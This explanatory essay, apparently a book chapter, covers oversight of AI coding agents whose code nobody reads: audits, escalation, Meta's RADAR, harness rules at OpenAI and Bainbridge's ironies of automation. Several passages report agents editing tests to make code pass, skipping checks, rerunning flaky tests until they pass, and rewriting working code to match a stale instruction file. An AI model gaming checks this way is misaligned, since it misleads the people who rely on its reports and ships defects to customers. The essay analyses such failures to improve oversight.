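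Extrapolating from past repairs does not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli examined data on a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six stages of bug removal. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also concludes that the reliability one can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

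Reliability targets are hard to verify even for an online shop, which can tolerate more failures than an aircraft. To be 95% confident that fewer than one refund in 100,000 goes wrong, the shop would need to check 300,000 consecutive refunds and find no errors, by the rule of three. At 3,000 refunds a month, this would take more than eight years. Every change that could affect refunds would also restart the count, because a different version of the program handled the earlier ones.

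Butler and Finelli acknowledge that very low failure rates can be measured for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run much faster than in real life. The refund function might qualify, because testers could simulate 300,000 refunds in an afternoon. These would have to resemble real refunds, and the team would need an automatic way to judge each result, such as checking that the refunds on an order never exceed the payment.

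### What to sample besides code

Some defects are easier to find in the specifications than in the code. Someone who knows the business can read a sample of specifications and notice rules that are wrong or out of date, such as a refund limit that applies to each refund separately.

Changes to tests deserve separate attention, since agents sometimes edit a test to make their code pass. A script can list every deleted test and every altered expected result, and the list may be short enough for a person to read in full.

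Logs of agents' runs can show that an agent skipped a check or repeated an unreliable test until it passed. According to Osmani, the web company Vercel labels every run in its software factory as "success", "flawed", "blocked" or "manual", releases only the successes, and sends the rest back into the system. An auditor should sample the successes most heavily, because a run wrongly labelled "success" puts a defect into the product.

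Osmani would also record how long each stage takes. In his trial factory, a feature that passed every check the first time took 7 minutes, while one with two rejections and a human decision took 56. Without such timings, a team knows that a run was flawed but not how long it took to find out. He also suggests tracking the cost of each merged change and the code's "shelf life", presumably how long it lasts before someone replaces it.

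User complaints can expose problems that nobody specified or tested for. If the team traces a random sample of complaints back to the changes responsible, it can learn which kinds of work cause trouble. But people complain only about harm they notice, and rarely about mistakes in their favour. The shop can find some of the unreported errors by regularly comparing its refund records with the payment company's statements, which the shop's agents did not produce.

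Bun's published count of 19 regressions after its port to Rust resembles an outcome audit, but it includes only faults that somebody happened to find, so it is a minimum rather than an estimate of the total. Outsiders could judge a team's process only if the team published how many changes it sampled, how it chose them, what share of planted faults its readers caught, and how severe the real defects were.

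## Deciding which changes and failures still go to a person

An audit uses a random sample to measure how often the team's process fails. To stop serious defects before release, the team instead has to send a person the changes most likely to cause harm. Escalation can start in five ways.

| What starts it | What the person receives | What the person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| The change belongs to a fixed category, such as payments | The diff, the specification and the test results | Approve it, reject it or send it back |
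| Its risk score is too high | The same, with the score and preferably the reasons for it | Approve it, ask for more tests or have the agent split it up |
| The automatic checks disagree | The conflicting findings | Which finding is right, and whether a check needs repair |
| The agent asks for help | A question, preferably with the options | Answer, grant access, narrow the task or take it over |
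| An alarm goes off in the live product | Measurements and a list of recent releases | Roll back, pause the agents or order a repair |

Fixed categories are the easiest to set up. A team lists the files that handle login, payments, data deletion and the interfaces that customers' own programs use, and a script sends every change in those files to a person. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) cites similar advice from Shavit and colleagues, who recommend human approval for consequential or irreversible actions. However, the script checks only which files a change touches, not what the change does. It would send a spelling correction in the shop's refund code to a person, but let through a change to a shared rounding function that the refund code depends on.

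A risk score can catch some of these indirect cases. A statistical model uses earlier changes to estimate how likely a new one is to cause an incident, and any change that scores above a threshold goes to a person. A reviewer who receives only the score knows to be careful but not what to look for.

Disagreement among checks is a less dependable guide to when a person is needed than it seems. Suppose a team merges a change if two reviewing agents approve it, rejects it if both object, and calls a person if they differ. If each agent misses 20% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier example, they both catch 720 of 1,000 defects, disagree about 160 and both miss 120. If their misses were independent, they would disagree about 320 and both miss only 40. Few disagreements can therefore mean that the two agents miss the same defects.

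Agents also stop to ask for help. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to get a password or other access in 12%, and to get approval before acting in 11%. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments, and an agent that has misread the cap on refunds has no reason to ask about it. A developer can also switch the questions off, for example with the prompt-suppressing flags listed in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*.

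An alarm in production differs from the other routes because the harm has already begun. The person sees a symptom, such as failed payments, and often has to limit the damage before anyone knows the cause.

A person who receives a case needs enough information to act on it. Osmani wants each handoff to record what happened, what remains to be done and why the agent is handing the work over. His trial factory correctly stopped its first task because it lacked information, but he couldn't tell where to put his answer. He also describes how the software company Warp labels each incoming task as ready to implement, ready to specify, in need of information or on hold. Agents pick up only tasks marked ready, so a person can put a task on hold without rejecting it.

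### When a review is worth its cost

Let p and d again be the share of changes with a serious defect and the share of those defects that a reviewer notices. Let L be the loss if a defect reaches customers and C the cost of the review. On average, a review pays for itself when

p × d × L > C

This is Deming's inspection rule with an imperfect inspector, and a team can apply it separately to each kind of change. If 1% of changes are defective, review catches 60% of defects and each review costs $100, L must exceed 100 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6), or about $16,700, for review to be worthwhile. Few faults on a help page cost that much, but one that overcharges every customer easily could.

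The team has to account for its other protections when it estimates these numbers. L is lower if the team can roll the change back within minutes, and d is the reviewer's detection rate on defects that the earlier gates missed. A test by Anthropic shows that this rate can be much lower than a reviewer's general detection rate.

A coding agent can ask a person for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt for a clearly dangerous command among ordinary ones. The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 that the classifier let through, so people who saw only what the classifier had passed would catch about 5% of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6%.

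Anthropic sells the product that uses this classifier. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and the prompts concerned single commands rather than finished changes. Still, the test is a reason not to assume that a person added after an automatic check will catch her usual share of problems.

A more serious weakness of the rule is that teams know least about p and L when a change is novel. If a team has updated a library 5,000 times, it can count how many updates went wrong. But when it adds its first subscription plan, p could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. With the same reviewer, the minimum loss that justifies a review could then be anywhere from $1,700 to $167,000. The team also knows little about L, because nobody has yet seen the new feature fail. A risk score has the same weakness, since it is based on earlier changes and is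 reliable only for similar ones.

A clean record also takes a long time to build. By the rule of three, 300 changes without a defect show only that p is probably below 1%. That justifies skipping the $100 review if a defect would cost less than about $16,700. If a defect could cost $1 million, p would have to be below one in 6,000, and the team would need 18,000 clean changes to establish that. For new kinds of work, it makes more sense to treat novelty as a reason for review than to put guesses into the formula.

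### Why most escalated changes are fine

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes a day, ten of them bad, and a filter flags 90% of the bad changes and 5% of the good ones. It sends nine bad changes and about 49 good ones to people, 58 in all, so only 15% of what the reviewers read is bad. One bad change a day goes through without anyone seeing it.

| Filter | Bad changes per 1,000 | Sent to people | Share of those that are bad | Bad changes missed |
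|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 10 | 58 | 15% | 1 |
| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 17 | 41% | 3 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1 | 51 | 2% | 0.1 |

A stricter threshold for flagging avoids most of the false alarms but lets three bad changes through instead of one. In the last row, where the agents improve and the filter does not, reviewers read almost as many changes as before, and nearly all of them are good.

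The filter still saves a lot of work. In the audit example, reviewers spent 500 hours reading all 1,000 changes and stopped six of the ten bad ones. Reading only the 58 flagged changes would take 29 hours and stop 5.4 bad ones on average. But this estimate assumes reviewers read as carefully when 85% of the alarms are false, and the evidence on permission prompts suggests they might not.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. In the test with the dangerous command, however, testers stopped it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Plans come up less often than commands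 and involve choices users care about, which may be why people read them.

In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic has since made the classifier the default for most individual and team subscribers. It blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and Claude then usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to prompting a person. Anthropic still recommends that people check the agent's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

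### Tasks that can run unattended

In Osmani's view, a task can run without a person only if the check on its result is cheap, runs often and is hard to fake. If a check is too expensive to run on every attempt, agents will build on unchecked work. If it runs only once a week, a fault can spread through many changes before anyone notices. And if an agent can satisfy the check without doing the work, passing it is little evidence that the work was done. Osmani adds that the check should return its result immediately and that its standard should not drift.

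He counts compilers' type checks, tests of general properties and a reviewing agent with a proper set of criteria among the checks that qualify. The reviewing agent is a doubtful inclusion, because a reviewer that runs on the same model as the author tends to miss the same problems. Short tasks are also easier to check than long ones. Osmani quotes a rule of thumb from Dex Horthy, co-founder of the toolmaker HumanLayer, that an agent works well for three to ten steps and starts to lose track of the task after 20. This is one practitioner's impression, and the numbers will change as models do.

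By the same reasoning, a person should stay involved where a wrong result would do a lot of damage and only a person can recognise it. The shop's refund function shows why both matter. Its tests were easy to run, ran on every change, and hadn't been faked, but a program that refunded the same coat twice would have passed them. The conditions describe how well a check runs, so a team also has to ask whether the check covers what could go wrong.

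### How Meta approves changes automatically

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published system for deciding which changes skip human review. Over a year, the number of changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51%, and changes written by people had roughly doubled in size. The company built RADAR, which approves low-risk changes automatically and sends the rest to people.

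RADAR combines several of the routes above. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that already requires additional reviewers. A risk score then ranks the change against others. The 10% of changes ranked riskiest include 60% of those that cause incidents. Finally, a language model reads the code and classifies each part as a safe type, such as removing unused code, or a risky one, such as a suspected logic error. The model can approve the change only if it classifies every part as safe and rates its confidence at least eight out of ten. For most agent-written changes, failing any one check sends the change to a person.

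The permitted level of risk depends on who or what made the change. By default, a person's change can go live before human review only if it is among the safest 5%, and it can skip review entirely if it passes stricter criteria. Much of the agents' work follows what Meta calls runbooks, which are standard instructions for one type of task. Changes from a runbook must normally be among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if the runbook has a strong record. Each runbook also needs 60 days without an incident, few reverts and a minimum number of accepted changes. Changes from runbooks with "test" in their name always go to people, so that agents don't alter the tests unsupervised. Even an approved change waits for a set time, during which a person can stop it.

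RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Its changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. RADAR selected the safest changes, so these rates do not show that automatic approval is safer than human review. Selection by risk score alone can produce a large gap. If the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of the harmful ones, changes in that group are 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as the rest, whoever reviews them. Adams and colleagues warn that changes were not assigned to RADAR at random. They add in a footnote that experts examined every incident and, as far as the brief wording shows, thought that a human reviewer would have caught none of them.

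Meta also relaxed its threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues write that safety did not suffer. But they give only totals for all the changes, so the newly admitted ones could have a worse record. Their claim that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" can't be right as worded, since no reduction can exceed 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

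The results are good evidence that a company with extensive tests and staged releases can stop reading many routine changes without a visible rise in incidents. They provide little evidence about smaller teams, which may have too few past incidents to train a risk score.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Individual developers have also moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn was about 45 seconds.

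Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A new user who approves every command has little reason to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in to redirect it. These users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, in the terms of the first section. *Hedwig* (2026) found a similar preference in a small survey. Of 21 mostly very experienced developers, 11 wanted the agent to check in at milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

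The figures can also be read less reassuringly. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Neither percentage shows how many dangerous mistakes people noticed. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

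In requests that other companies' software sent to Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see reviews that happened later in a customer's own process.

### Bainbridge's ironies

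Sending people only selected cases changes their job. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) studied operators of industrial plants who had gone from controlling a process by hand to watching a computer control it. The designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators an arbitrary collection of tasks. The hard parts of the job became harder because the computer had taken over the easy parts.

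Bainbridge argued that people lose skills they don't use, so an expert operator who has only watched for a year may be a beginner when she has to take over. She also needs more skill than normal running requires, because something has gone wrong, and she lacks a current picture of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but an operator responding to an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

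Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem, because laboratory studies have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has failed, and too many flashing lights confuse the operator. Some plants made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a developer can click "approve" on her fiftieth prompt without noticing what it says.

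The comparison with software is close in some respects. In the example where only 0.1% of changes were bad, a reviewer who handled ten flagged changes a day would see a bad one less than once a week. She would get little practice at recognising them, and she would know the surrounding code less well than if she had written it. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. A coding agent could likewise hide a fault by repeatedly restarting a failing service.

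The comparison is weaker on time pressure. A plant operator may have seconds, whereas a change awaiting approval can usually wait until the reviewer has read the surrounding code. Bainbridge's warning about sudden takeovers therefore applies mainly to production alarms, and less to those if the team can roll back first and investigate afterwards. She recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping was simple and cheap.

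Later work suggests that the problem persists. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found in case studies that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gathers early evidence that sustained use of AI reduces vigilance and weakens skills. It adds that some people may never develop the expertise needed to supervise an agent, and that experts also rely too much on AI, for example when an experienced developer has an agent write in an unfamiliar programming language.

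Bainbridge's main remedy was practice. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or train on a simulator if that was impossible. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general ways of solving problems rather than fixed responses. A software team can arrange such practice more easily than a power station can, by having engineers repair some faults without an agent and rehearse outages on a copy of the live system. It could also plant known faults among the escalated changes, as long as it tells the reviewers afterwards which faults it planted. Bainbridge opposed making the automatic system fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it.

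She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the most investment in training. A software team therefore has to use some of the time it saves on review for practice, and more of that time as escalations become rarer.

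## Turning repeated failures into rules for the agents

When an audit, an escalation or a customer's complaint reveals a failure, an engineer can change the harness as well as the faulty code, as Morris advises. In teams that don't read their code, engineers spend much of their time working on the harness.

Suppose an agent adds gift vouchers to the online shop and stores their value as decimal fractions, which computers often only approximate, so some totals are a cent off. An engineer first has to decide whether the fault is isolated. If the agent misread one vague task, she only needs to correct the code. If she finds the same fault in three other changes, the cause is probably that nothing in the codebase tells agents how to store money.

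She can then make the fault impossible by design. For example, she could have an agent introduce a data type that holds only whole cents, and make every payment function accept only that type. Code that passes a fraction to one of these functions would no longer compile. Or she could add an automatic check that rejects decimal arithmetic on prices. The check is quicker to build, but it recognizes prices by their names in the code, so it will miss a price named "x".

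A recurring fault will come back if it is treated as isolated, while a rule against an isolated fault burdens every later change for no benefit. If a check takes eight hours to build and maintain, and each occurrence of the fault wastes two hours, the check must prevent four occurrences to recover the time spent on it, or more if it raises false alarms. Agents that produce dozens of changes a day can quickly repeat a fault that many times.

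### How an audit by agents became a set of fixed checks

Davis, Amusuo and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment*, call this process governance conversion. They studied a project in which one of them, a software engineering professor, spent 12 weeks in spring 2026 building a system that makes teaching documents accessible to people with disabilities, for instance by adding image descriptions to slides. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code, and the professor inspected almost none of it.

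The professor wanted the system's components to stay separate, with rules about which could use which. At first he wrote these rules into instructions for a group of agents, his "audit crew", which searched the code for violations. When the repository grew too large for an agent to consider at once, he divided the audits into zones. The audits were expensive, their results varied from run to run, and violations kept accumulating.

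He decided that the problem kept recurring because the system's architecture was not recorded in a form that a program could read. So he created a catalogue listing each zone's folders, boundary type and checks.

At first the audit crew used the catalogue only to decide where to look. Then, zone by zone, ordinary programs replaced the agents. Some programs inspected the code without running it, and others tested it as it ran. In the shop, an entry might state that only the payments component may contact the card company, and a program would reject any other component that tried to.

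Davis and colleagues class this as a change of architecture, which they define as a change that designs out a kind of failure. That classification seems generous, since an agent can still write code that crosses a boundary, and a check then has to catch it. They acknowledge that some of their cases combine design and checking.

Agents had been breaking rules that weren't in their instructions, failing a check and then spending time on repairs. The catalogue also allowed the professor to build a tool that looks up which rules govern the files an agent is about to change and adds them to its instructions before it starts.

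### What one engineer built in 12 weeks

The product came to 420,000 lines of code. The material supporting it was 2.75 times as large.

| Supporting material | Lines |
|---|---|
| Tests and other checks that run the program | 405,000 |
| Documentation for agents | 247,000 |
| Checks that inspect code without running it | 238,000 |
| Tools | 162,000 |
| Infrastructure for running the agents | 110,000 |

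The professor kept 88 notes on events that seemed important to him, and 72 of them concerned engineering. Of these, 35 were about controls, such as tests and automatic checks, and 20 were about architecture. The rest dealt with costs, ways of thinking about the work and what the AI could do. The project ended up with 577 custom checks in addition to standard ones. When a failure got past one mechanism, he usually added another, and he built up 14 layers against frequent failures in how agents handed work to each other.

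He relied on automatic checks because agents don't always follow written rules. The repository has 18,662 commits, or about 220 a day over the 12 weeks. If a rule applied to every commit and agents ignored it in only 1% of them, the chance of at least one violation on a given day would be 89% (1 − 0.99²²⁰). *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an experiment in which turning written instructions into executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

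Checks can enforce only what they measure. People at several institutions tried the system, and some found documents that passed the accessibility checkers but had lost their meaning. A checker might accept any description of a chart, even one that left out what the chart showed. In response, the professor built his own checks from the accessibility standard, which covers more of a document's meaning than the existing checkers did. Davis and colleagues do not report how often documents lost meaning after that change.

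The process has a serious weakness because it starts only when somebody notices a failure. Work that passed the checks went into the product, and in this case users noticed what the checks had missed. The professor presumably also did not read most of the 1.16 million supporting lines, so a faulty check could have gone unnoticed as easily as faulty code.

### How far the case can be trusted

The study documents closely how one person worked but gives much less evidence about the quality of the result. It did not measure defect rates or compare the system with a version built another way. It reports that the professor moved about 100,000 lines of the web interface to another programming language in two days with "no defects observed under the project's checks", but those checks could have missed some defects.

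The professor wrote the notes, led the sorting of them into categories and co-wrote the paper, so he may have remembered or selected events that fitted his theory. A second author independently classified ten of the notes and mostly agreed with him. The study also covers only one person using one set of AI tools, and the authors expect larger organisations to have problems that this case couldn't reveal.

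He later applied the same rules from the start to two smaller projects, of 50,000 and 36,000 lines. Early progress was faster, but new kinds of failure appeared in both. This suggests that a team can reuse part of a harness but can't complete one in advance.

The paper also reports that the project harmed the professor. He used the tools obsessively, neglected personal relationships and suffered physical strain from long sessions. An engineer might not be able to sustain this pace for years, whatever the quality of the code.

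### OpenAI's rules for a million lines

Lopopolo's team at OpenAI developed a similar practice on a larger product. Whenever Codex struggled, the engineers asked what tool or information it lacked and had Codex add that to the repository. The team started in August 2025 with an empty repository and a ban on handwritten code. Over five months, it grew from three engineers to seven and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that the work would have taken ten times as long by hand.

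They gave the product a strict architecture. Each area of the business has the same six layers, from data types to the user interface, and dependencies between layers may run in only one direction. Areas must access shared functions, such as login, through a single interface. Linters, programs that search code for forbidden patterns, reject code that breaks these rules, and their error messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix it. Lopopolo writes that companies usually postpone such rules until they have hundreds of engineers.

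The team first put all its written instructions into AGENTS.md, a file Codex reads when it starts work. This failed because the long file crowded out the task, and soon nobody could tell which rules still applied. The team cut the file to about 100 lines that point to other documents. Linters check that these documents are current and correctly linked, and an agent regularly looks for ones that no longer match the code and proposes corrections.

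Codex also copied whatever it found in the repository, including bad code. For a while, the engineers spent every Friday, or 20% of their time, cleaning up. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the Friday sessions began when the third engineer joined and pull requests came in faster than the team could review them.

The engineers then turned the corrections they kept making into written "golden principles". For example, agents should use shared functions instead of writing their own, and should check the form of incoming data instead of guessing it. Agents now search for violations in the background and submit small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute.

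A single failure can lead to a rule in the same way. In the Latent Space interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo describes an alarm caused by a missing timeout, which is a limit on how long a program waits for an answer. He had Codex fix the fault and add a rule to the team's reliability document requiring a timeout on every network call. The team could then use the document to write tests or instruct a reviewing agent. If a written rule proves too weak, the engineers turn it into code.

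### Whether anyone at OpenAI read the code before it was merged

Lopopolo's article says only that human review is optional. The Latent Space hosts go further, claiming "0% human review" in the title of their interview with him. In the interview, Lopopolo says that the team has "moved beyond even the humans reviewing the code" and that most human review now happens after merging.

Other parts of the interview show that "0%" is an exaggeration. He describes a system called Symphony, which assigns tasks to agents and passes some finished pull requests to a person, who either accepts the change or has an agent start over. He also mentions glancing at a diff before approving it. So most changes apparently merged without a person reading them first, and some got a quick look.

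Lopopolo compares himself to the technical lead of a 500-person organisation, who can't read every change but can use a representative sample to learn where people are struggling. He reads changes after they are merged, as a kind of audit of the results, but he gives no sample sizes or defect counts. A person also decides when to prepare a release, and someone must approve a short trial of the application before it goes to users.

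He acknowledges the example's limits. The team started from scratch, and its application had no strict uptime requirements. He warns that other teams would need to make a similar investment, and writes that his team does not yet know how well the architecture of a fully agent-written system will hold up over years. The published account covers only five months.

In *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, written for Thoughtworks, Birgitta Böckeler (2026) points out that the measures in OpenAI's account mostly protect the code's internal quality. She says the account lacks an explanation of how the team verified that the product did what it should, and notes that OpenAI benefits if people believe AI can maintain code. Her criticism is largely fair. The agents did operate the application and record videos of their fixes, but OpenAI published no results from such tests. In a later talk, Lopopolo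 said that tests of the finished application had been weak at first because the agents lacked the tools and instructions to install and inspect it.

Tessl reports that the team's output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week, but OpenAI's article gives 3.5 per day for the early period. The daily figure fits the total of 1,500 much better, because even seven engineers at 3.5 a week would have produced only about 540 in 22 weeks. With the daily figure, the increase would be about fourfold instead of twentyfold.

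### What the work costs and who can do it

Davis and colleagues estimate that their project cost about $60,000. The professor's salary accounted for $50,000, cloud hosting for $6,000, and the product's own use of AI models and his Claude subscriptions for $2,000 each. These sums don't show how much went into the harness, but its size suggests a large share. The subscriptions had a flat price, so a company that pays per token could face a much larger bill. Lopopolo recommends using a billion tokens a day, which the hosts of Latent Space estimate would cost $2,000 to $3,000. Over 20 working days, that comes to $40,000 to $60,000.

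Teams also work more slowly at first. Lopopolo says that for the first month and a half he worked ten times more slowly than he would have by hand. Later, his team still met for 45 minutes every day to keep up with changes.

A team can write rules for a new product as it grows, but an older product may already contain thousands of violations when the first rule is written. Böckeler compares adding a harness to an old codebase with running a code checker on it for the first time and drowning in alerts. She doubts it would always be worth the effort. The shop could apply a new rule only to changed lines, as teams often do with code checkers, but agents would still find and copy the old code around those lines.

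The skill needed to find such remedies is harder to obtain. The professor drew on 16 years of experience as an engineer and researcher to recognize that unreliable audits called for a catalogue instead of more auditors. A less experienced engineer might have kept giving the audit crew more instructions. Claude did not suggest such remedies at first, though it began to offer plausible ones once the codebase contained enough examples. Davis and colleagues leave open whether beginners could get similar results.

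An engineer also needs the authority to change the system. The professor could redesign any component the day he saw a problem. In a large company, an engineer who notices that agents keep mishandling refunds may not own the payments code or the shared checks, and may only be able to patch each case.

### When rules conflict or outlive their purpose

Teams find it easier to add rules than to remove them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a study of 1,867 repositories in which instruction files grew by 226% on average over their lifetimes, and older instructions were less likely to be deleted. The same paper cites a survey of 99 practitioners, 78% of whom said they had changed rules to correct an AI's mistakes, most often by adding a prohibition. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites research in which 74% of instructions had no stated reason. Someone who doesn't know which failure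 led to a rule can't easily judge whether it is safe to delete.

A rule that is right in general can also be wrong in a particular case, as one of the Latent Space hosts suggested to Lopopolo. His team has used linters to require that network calls have timeouts and are retried after a failure. In the online shop, a retry could cause the repeated €30 refund described earlier, unless the payment company recognised the second request as a repeat.

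Lopopolo answered that agents are allowed to object to rules. The team had learned to allow this after the agents reviewing code "bullied" the agents writing it, which accepted every comment and never finished. It told the reviewing agents to favour merging and let the writing agents postpone or reject suggestions. This flexibility lets an agent reject useful rules as well as harmful ones.

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists contradictory instructions among the common mistakes in these files and quotes Anthropic's warning that Claude may follow either one arbitrarily. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. An experiment with 1,650 sessions, cited by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, found that neither conflicting instructions nor file length had a statistically significant effect on how well agents followed instructions.

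The evidence that outdated rules cause harm is stronger. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from Xu and Wu's *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), agents mostly followed an old instruction file over newer code. Claude Code pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned the contradiction, and in 20 of its 80 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

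Xu and Wu attribute this to training that teaches models to rank instructions above text they find while working, which protects them from malicious commands hidden in files. The same training makes an agent follow an outdated description of the code over the code itself. When Xu and Wu added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when the two conflict and to report the conflict, the share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%.

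The sentence is easy to add, but the experiment covered only small projects in which the file was always wrong. If the shop had just decided to store money in whole cents, the new rule would be right and most of the code would be out of date. An agent with this sentence in its instructions might keep writing decimal fractions. It could also follow the bad patterns that OpenAI's golden principles are meant to remove.

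Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested whether old rules were still needed. The paper covers 118 recorded agent failures over six weeks in a personal repository of documents and scripts. Stale documentation accounted for 48 of them. Each new check stopped one form of stale documentation, but another form appeared within nine days. At least 39 of the 118 failures recurred after a fix, although many of the fixes only corrected a document without adding a rule or check.

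In a replay of five old failures on a newer model, the agent completed four of the tasks, and in three of them it no longer made the mistake, even without the fix. The only mistake that came back when its check was missing was a failure to update a count in the documentation. Better models may therefore make some rules about agents' behaviour unnecessary, but documents will keep going out of date as long as the code changes.

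Three replays per condition were too few to justify deleting a rule that prevents serious harm. A mistake that occurs in half of all runs would be absent from all three 12.5% of the time. The method is still useful. If the shop recorded which failure led to each rule, it could repeat the original task 50 times on a copy of its code, with and without the rule, whenever it changed models. It could then drop a formatting rule that made no difference and keep the one about refunds.

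## Who answers for a change that nobody read

However well a team maintains its rules, some faulty changes will reach customers, and people will ask who is responsible. They may be asking who can explain the failure, who has to repair it, who takes the professional blame, or who pays for the damage. When one developer wrote the change and another approved it, those two people are usually the answer to the first three questions. If nobody read the code, the answer may be several people or nobody.

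### One faulty release, traced twice

Suppose the online shop is losing sales to dropped connections, so its checkout now repeats a payment request that gets no answer. One weekend the payment company responds slowly. The shop's server stops waiting and repeats requests that have already succeeded. By Monday the shop has charged 400 customers twice for €60 orders and owes them €24,000.

In a conventional team, the developer who wrote the change can explain that she expected the payment company to recognise a repeated request. She knows the code and can correct it that morning. The reviewer can say whether he asked about that assumption. Their manager will probably blame both. The shop returns the money, because the customers bought from the shop and have no contract with its developers.

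Now suppose agents wrote, tested and reviewed the change. A product manager owns the specification, which asked for fewer failed payments and did not mention double charges. An engineer owns the harness, which includes a general rule that agents must retry network calls. An operations manager approved the release after seeing that every check had passed.

| | With an author and a reviewer | With owners of the specification and harness, and a release approver |
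|---|---|---|
| Explaining the failure | The author remembers what she assumed | Each person knows a part, and the logs have to supply the rest |
| Repairing it | The author corrects the code | An agent can correct the code, but the harness owner must also change the rule |
| Professional blame | Mostly the author and reviewer | Open to dispute, though only the approver signed the release |
| Damages | The shop | The shop |

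When nobody has read a change, the ability to explain it suffers most. The agent's session is over, and a model prompted for the reason behind a line will generate a plausible one with no memory of writing the line. Human authors also forget, and may have left the company, but a team with no human author to ask depends entirely on what it recorded.

### The approver as scapegoat

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, she argued that a human operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash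 of Air France Flight 447.

If a shop's release approver approves 50 changes in an eight-hour day, she has less than ten minutes for each, while a careful reading takes about half an hour. She can confirm that the tests passed, but she has little chance of finding a fault in the payment code.

Seemann expects courts to hold such a person responsible anyway. He imagines a developer telling a judge that the model wrote the bug, and the judge answering that the developer signed off on the release and that a court can sentence him but not an LLM. Seemann points out that even if an automated process produced fewer defects than any human one, some would still be serious. A company can apologise for a wrong discount and compensate the customer, but it can't undo a fatal dose of radiation. He doesn't claim that the blame would be fair. He expects people to take the risk, and compares them with Danish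 Tesla drivers, who remain responsible for the car while its driver-assistance system steers.

*Who is liable for code written by LLMs?* (Seemann, ploeh blog, March 2026) argues that the search for a scapegoat tends to end near the bottom of the organisation. Nobody can punish a model, the AI company will say it never intended anyone to use the model unsupervised, and the manager will say that the developer had the technical job. The article's example is James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer who went to prison over the company's emissions fraud.

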